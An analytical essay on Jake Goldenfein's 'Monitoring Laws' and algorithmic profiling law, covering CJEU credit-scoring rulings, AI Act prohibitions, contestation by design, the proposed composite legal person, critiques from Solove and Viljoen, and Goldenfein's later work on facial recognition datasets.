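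The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) describes credit scoring much as Goldenfein describes actuarial identity. A credit agency assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that she will behave as they did. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender would have no details of the score to disclose. Under Article 22, such a decision is unlawful unless one of the article's exceptions applies.

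The ruling partly closes the human-involvement loophole that worried Goldenfein in 2019. Article 22 now applies even when a bank official makes the final decision, if low scores almost always lead to refusal. But the judges also said that national laws permitting such decisions must require "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures". German law already required a scientifically recognised method. Statisticians will strongly influence how these terms are interpreted, which is close to what Goldenfein feared.

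The second case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. The company had relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, but the information the agency gave her suggested her credit was very good. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and cited trade secrecy when she asked for more.

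The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form that the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

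This is good evidence against the strong version of Goldenfein's worry, since judges defined "explanation" and rejected a company's account of it. It does not refute the weaker version, because the court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Goldenfein thinks such explanations leave the chosen way of measuring people in place, which makes them less useful than explanations of the decision-making process itself.

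An equivalent explanation would give Martin more than a correct file does, because he would know which facts put him in his category and could tell a human official why they mislead in his case. But the two rulings concern private credit agencies, and the GDPR does not cover police and prosecutors when they process data to deal with crime. A separate EU directive covers them, but its right of access does not include the logic behind an automated decision.

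The rights may also shrink. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR that would turn Article 22 from a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member state governments had agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

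### What the AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some practices outright, an approach Goldenfein accepted but thought insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including predicting that an individual will commit a crime and recognising emotions in workplaces and schools. Those two bans took effect in February 2025. The Commission said it would begin enforcing the prohibitions on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

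Both bans are limited. The ban on crime prediction covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or on an assessment of someone's personality. Police may still use software to predict where crime will happen, or to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for national security. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the ban on emotion recognition has narrow medical and safety exceptions. That ban does not cover a lie detector that questions travellers at a border, one of the examples in Goldenfein's article.

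Many systems that escape the bans count as "high-risk" and will have to meet requirements such as human oversight. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these requirements for systems in law enforcement, credit assessment and other fields, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. In late 2026 the bans apply, but most of the remaining risk tools do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

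The reasoning behind the crime ban supports Goldenfein's argument more than its scope does. The Act's preamble states that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, so a police force could not defend a banned tool by proving that it was accurate and unbiased. Legislators rejected actuarial identity as a sufficient basis for suspecting someone, but they did so through an ordinary prohibition, without creating a new kind of legal person. Because of the word "solely", officials can still use the same statistics if they add other evidence, although the Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Commission's guidelines require that evidence to be real, substantial and meaningful.

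### Pasquale's case for access

Frank Pasquale's 2025 book on data access is the best reply to the idea that access is useless when the data are correct. Pasquale accepts that people need access to find errors, but adds that a system can use accurate and relevant data and still discriminate against a group, which outsiders can't discover without seeing what went into it. The book concerns private companies and expressly leaves state data collection aside.

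His invented lender collects 500 pieces of information on each of 100,000 past borrowers, including the websites they visited, their groceries, their music playlists and their arrest records. When the firm finds that an applicant called Alice visited the *New York Times* website fifty times in one day, it deletes the figure as a probable browser glitch. It also has to decide what a good borrower is, since someone who constantly pays late fees may earn a lender more than someone who pays on time.

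Each of these decisions could have gone another way, and Alice could challenge them even if every fact about her were right. Access to a record of deleted visits and chosen targets could therefore serve Goldenfein's aim of showing people that a computed identity is one interpretation among several. His article understates the value of transparency by treating it mainly as a defence against misrepresentation.

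Access also works better for groups than for a lone applicant. Pasquale notes that unions, journalists and campaigners have used it to expose troubling practices, much as Rodotà hoped in 1973. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that Uber drivers have used GDPR requests to defend their rights as workers. A thousand people in Martin's category could compare their files and learn which facts the tool left out, which none of them could learn alone.

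They would still need a way to make the agency act on what they found. The two CJEU rulings let people demand reasons and contest a result, but do not require a company to try another way of interpreting those people. Goldenfein tries to build that possibility into the system through his idea of contestation by design.

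## The composite legal person: Goldenfein's proposal and the response to the book

Martin's file is correct, and his risk score is 20 per cent. He can challenge the facts about him but not how the tool interprets them. In *Person, Place, and Contest in the World State*, Goldenfein looks at legal ideas that might let him challenge that interpretation and asks how engineers could build them into software.

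### Contestation by design

Contestation by design means building a profiling system so that people can challenge how it interprets them. An ordinary appeal comes after a decision and usually tests whether the agency applied its method properly. Goldenfein wants people to be able to challenge the method itself. He would do this by expanding the legal subject of algorithmic accountability from someone entitled to fair and explainable treatment into someone who can also dispute a computed interpretation.

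In his 2019 article, which gives a clearer idea of what this could involve, Goldenfein supports the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's proposal for "agonistic" machine learning, from the Greek word for a contest. An organisation that bases decisions on machine learning would have to explore other ways of turning the same person into data, and make them available. If two competent models give conflicting results about Martin, no one can claim that either simply shows what he is like. Hildebrandt connects this to a right to "non-computability". Despite its name, the right would still allow anyone to model people, but not to treat one model as the truth about a person.

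Goldenfein compares the idea to research on "disentangled" representations. The scores that a neural network computes from a face usually mix several causes, so one number may reflect the lighting, the angle of the head and the person's age. Researchers try to train networks in which each number follows a single cause. If that worked, a woman could show that her label changed when only the lighting changed. People would still have to decide which causes ought to count, and Goldenfein acknowledges that this kind of legal intervention needs more legal, conceptual and technical work.

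### What Martin could contest, and who would decide

If the tool counts arrests rather than convictions, Martin could ask why. He could also ask why it looks two years ahead. His best argument is about housing. He is one of the 250 people in his category who have a home to go to, and that group's reoffending rate is 10 per cent.

Suppose the agency has to run a second model that includes housing, and Martin's score falls to 10 per cent. If the agency adopts that model for everyone, the scores of the 750 people without a home rise from 20 per cent to about 23, although nothing about them has changed and none of them took part in the contest. The agency could spare them by letting each person choose between the models. But the 250 would choose the housing model and the 750 would keep the original, so the scores would predict 25 + 150 = 175 reoffenders when the real number is 200.

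Somebody therefore has to choose a model for all 1,000 people, or decide when one of them may depart from it. The publisher's summary of the chapter leaves open who. The agency's staff know the tool but have a stake in defending it. A judge is independent but sees one prisoner at a time and would need expert help. A regulator could consider the whole category, but Martin would then have less say in the result.

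Goldenfein is interested in "computational legal applications", so software might handle part of the contest. If it did, its designers would decide in advance which objections count. That is uncomfortably close to the outcome he himself complains about, in which data scientists may end up deciding what is fair.

### Context, boundaries and friction

In privacy scholarship, "context" usually refers to Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Nissenbaum, a philosopher, directs the institute at Cornell Tech where Goldenfein worked when the book came out. She holds that information always moves within a social setting, such as medicine or friendship, and that each setting has norms about where information may go. Judging a flow of information means asking who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes.

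A change in any of these can turn a proper flow of information into a violation. A patient tells her doctor about her depression, and the doctor tells a specialist, as she would expect. If the doctor tells her employer, he breaks the norms of medicine, though the information is the same. The theory also supports Goldenfein's objection to the Caripis ruling, since police who keep a protester's picture on file are a new recipient and hold it on different terms.

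Engineers can turn such norms into boundaries, for example by making it impossible to send a clinic's records to a parole tool. Friction slows a flow without blocking it. For example, an agency's software might require an official to write down a reason, or wait a day, before combining two databases.

Goldenfein extends the idea from flows of information to the shaping of behaviour. Suppose the probation service gives Martin an app that reminds him of appointments, and the app later starts offering him fewer appointments if he stays at home in the evenings. A rule about flows would not apply, because no data has left the probation service. But the app now steers how Martin spends his time, and a rule based on context could limit it to reminding him of appointments.

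The difficulty is deciding which norms to enforce. Doctors have had centuries to work out what they may repeat, while users of a new app have no settled customs. Police have established customs, but many of these involve collecting as much information as possible.

### The composite person as an interface

Goldenfein's composite legal person would be an identity meant to constrain profilers. It would work as an interface to the world state, the computed version of the world in which profilers encounter people. In computing, an interface is the layer through which two systems interact, and it determines what each can request from the other.

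Company law gives a rough idea of how this could work. A supplier with an unpaid bill generally has to sue the company and cannot take the shareholders' houses, because the law has put an artificial person between them. In the same way, a profiler might have to deal with Martin's composite person, which could refuse some requests for data, demand a second model or go to court.

That is only an analogy, because the published summary leaves most of the design open. The composite might combine Martin's own account of himself with official records and scores, or it might be little more than a bundle of rights attached to his data. He might have one composite for all purposes or one for each agency. The summary also doesn't specify what would happen to an agency that bypassed the composite, or who would act on its behalf. Somebody would need to, as directors do for companies and guardians do for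 children, and that role would carry a good deal of power over Martin.

It is also unclear why the solution has to be a new legal person. Martin is already one, and a legislature could give him all these rights directly. A separate entity is worth having only if it can do something he can't, such as respond to automated requests as fast as computers make them. The composite could also be dangerous, because if it held his records, scores and own account of himself in one place, it would be the fullest file on him in existence, and the police would want to read it.

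### Technical environments as jurisdictions

The book's closing chapter, *Law and Legal Automation in the World State*, deals with a type of control in which designers, without forbidding or forcing anything, arrange an environment so that people's rational choices serve a goal fixed in advance. When a ride-hailing app raises fares in one district at six o'clock, for example, every driver is free to go home, but the higher fares reliably draw drivers to where the company wants them. Goldenfein thinks legal scholars have paid too little attention to this type of control.

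He suggests thinking of these environments and the rules built into them as emerging jurisdictions. A jurisdiction is usually a territory or the reach of a court's authority. Leiter (2020), in *Cyber Sovereignty*, returns to an older sense of the word, the authority to speak the law. In that sense, a software protocol or a company's terms and conditions can be an exercise of jurisdiction.

The American law professor Lawrence Lessig had already argued in 1999 that the design of software regulates behaviour alongside law, social norms and markets. Goldenfein objects to setting law and technology apart and calls instead for an "intertwined image" of the two, in a passage that Leiter quotes from the closing chapter.

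On this view, rules built into technology are another form of law rather than its defeat. That is plausible for a payroll system that automatically applies a tax rate set by a parliament, but less so for the ride-hailing app, whose owner can change the rules overnight and offers drivers no court. Calling the app a jurisdiction is useful if it prompts legislators to demand published rules and a right of appeal, but it could also give a company's business decisions an authority that nobody has granted them. Leiter accepts the intertwined picture as a description, but argues that scholars still know too little about the conflicting interests and unequal power of those involved.

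### Solove and Viljoen on the limits of individual rights

Daniel Solove and Salomé Viljoen, two American scholars of privacy law, make arguments that apply to any plan that protects people by giving them more rights, although they were not writing about *Monitoring Laws*.

Solove thinks that rights can only be a "supporting actor" in privacy law, partly because a person may have to exercise several of them against hundreds of organisations, and do it again whenever the data change. Few people can judge the risks of handing over data, since the benefits are immediate and the harms are vague and distant. People's choices also affect others, as when someone's genetic data reveal something about her relatives. Solove would rely more on duties that apply whether or not anyone complains. Under a duty to keep accurate records, for example, the agency would have to do the work that a right to correct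 errors leaves to Martin.

The composite person could lighten this burden if it acted by default. Software or a professional representative might contest scores without waiting for Martin's instructions, and might understand the models better than he does. If he has to start each contest himself, the proposal adds to his burden. Boundaries and friction are less vulnerable to Solove's objection because they are structural measures of the kind Solove recommends, and they protect people who have never heard of them.

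Viljoen's objection is harder to answer. Her 2020 draft *Democratic Data* argues that companies collect data mainly to learn about populations, while privacy law gives individuals claims about their own data. Ari Waldman reviewed the draft for Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend new scholarship. He explains that Viljoen distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects her data from the horizontal relations among people who share some characteristic, whether or not they have met.

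In one example, a man uploads a picture of his tattoo, and a company uses it to train facial recognition software. The police later arrest someone else because the software linked him to that tattoo. The arrested man has a strong interest in what happened to the picture, but he never agreed to the website's terms, and rights over the uploader's data do not help him.

Martin's challenge has the same problem. His claim is against the agency, but his success raises the scores of 750 other people. If each of them also had a composite person, there would be 750 more claims, but still nobody would be responsible for deciding whether homelessness should count against people at all.

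Goldenfein could meet the objection by letting one composite person represent a whole risk category, much as a trade union represents a workforce. The word "composite" allows this, but in his announcement of the book he describes the new legal identities as a way to "connect individuals to their informational worlds", so a collective version would extend his idea. As it stands, the composite person only partly answers Solove and hardly answers Viljoen.

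### Endorsements, reviews and citations

The publisher's page for *Monitoring Laws* has three enthusiastic comments under the heading "Reviews". Mark Andrejevic of Monash University writes that the book offers the conceptual and historical resources for a new regulatory regime. Fleur Johns of the University of New South Wales praises it for stretching ideas of what legal thought might become, and Dan Hunter, then an executive dean at Queensland University of Technology, says it provides a roadmap to the future.

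These are endorsements the publisher uses to promote the book, not independent reviews. Goldenfein's announcement called them "Endorsements". Andrejevic co-wrote a 2022 article about facial recognition with Goldenfein. Hunter's "roadmap" seems generous for a twenty-page chapter that only sketches its main proposal.

No academic journal appears to have reviewed the book, though web searches can miss a review. Legal History Blog's *Goldenfein, "Monitoring Laws"* (2020) announces the book with the publisher's description. Cambridge's page records three works that cite it, though such counts are often incomplete. Leiter, for example, cites page 180 to support her view that states, companies and individuals all make rules for the internet, but her article does not discuss profiling or the composite person.

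### From persons to images: Goldenfein's later work

In *Privacy's Loose Grip on Facial Recognition*, Goldenfein again traces law's difficulties to a mismatch of ideas, this time about images. Privacy law treats a photograph as a representation that shows a person to a human viewer. Goldenfein argues that online photographs are better understood as "operational images", a term he takes from writers and artists including Harun Farocki and Trevor Paglen. An operational image is a step in an automated process. For example, when a shop's camera matches a customer to a watch list, the system can call security and lock the doors without anyone looking at a picture.

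In this chapter, Goldenfein gives existing law more credit than the book's general argument might suggest. He says that privacy law deals effectively with police watch lists. In 2020 judges found that South Wales Police had breached Article 8 by scanning crowds for listed faces, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to list and where to put the cameras. Goldenfein thinks the law works less well at an earlier stage, when companies and researchers gather the images that make facial recognition possible.

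Clearview AI collects about 1.5 billion online images a month and makes every face in them searchable. French and Australian regulators ruled against the company, partly because people who posted pictures would not have expected to end up in such a database. Goldenfein calls that expectation a "flimsy hook" because it may not last as people learn what happens to their pictures. He shows the same distrust of expectations in the book.

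Goldenfein has also changed his mind, or at least widened his view, about limits on police records. He cites *Monitoring Laws* for the principle that the police should not keep records on people who have done nothing suspicious, but argues that this is inadequate for Clearview. The company increasingly sells to private customers, and many other organisations are turning online pictures into databases.

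Some of these collections do not identify anyone. One, Brainwash, came from a café webcam that recorded customers waiting for coffee. Developers value such footage because it shows people moving naturally, unaware of the camera. A customer in it has no score or label to dispute, so a right to contest how software interprets her would be useless. But her picture can help a system recognise other people, which is the kind of horizontal relation that worries Viljoen.

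Goldenfein finds no legal regime that meaningfully limits this trade. The EU's AI Act bans untargeted scraping of faces to create facial recognition databases, but he expects that the ban won't affect most producers of image datasets. The chapter does not mention the composite legal person or propose another remedy.

His other recent titles also suggest a move from police files to data markets. His University of Melbourne profile lists a 2025 article on how people define the goods in dataset markets and a research grant for 2027 on the growth and governance of those markets. It also lists a 2023 article, *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making*, whose title points to the kind of collective claim that the composite person lacks.
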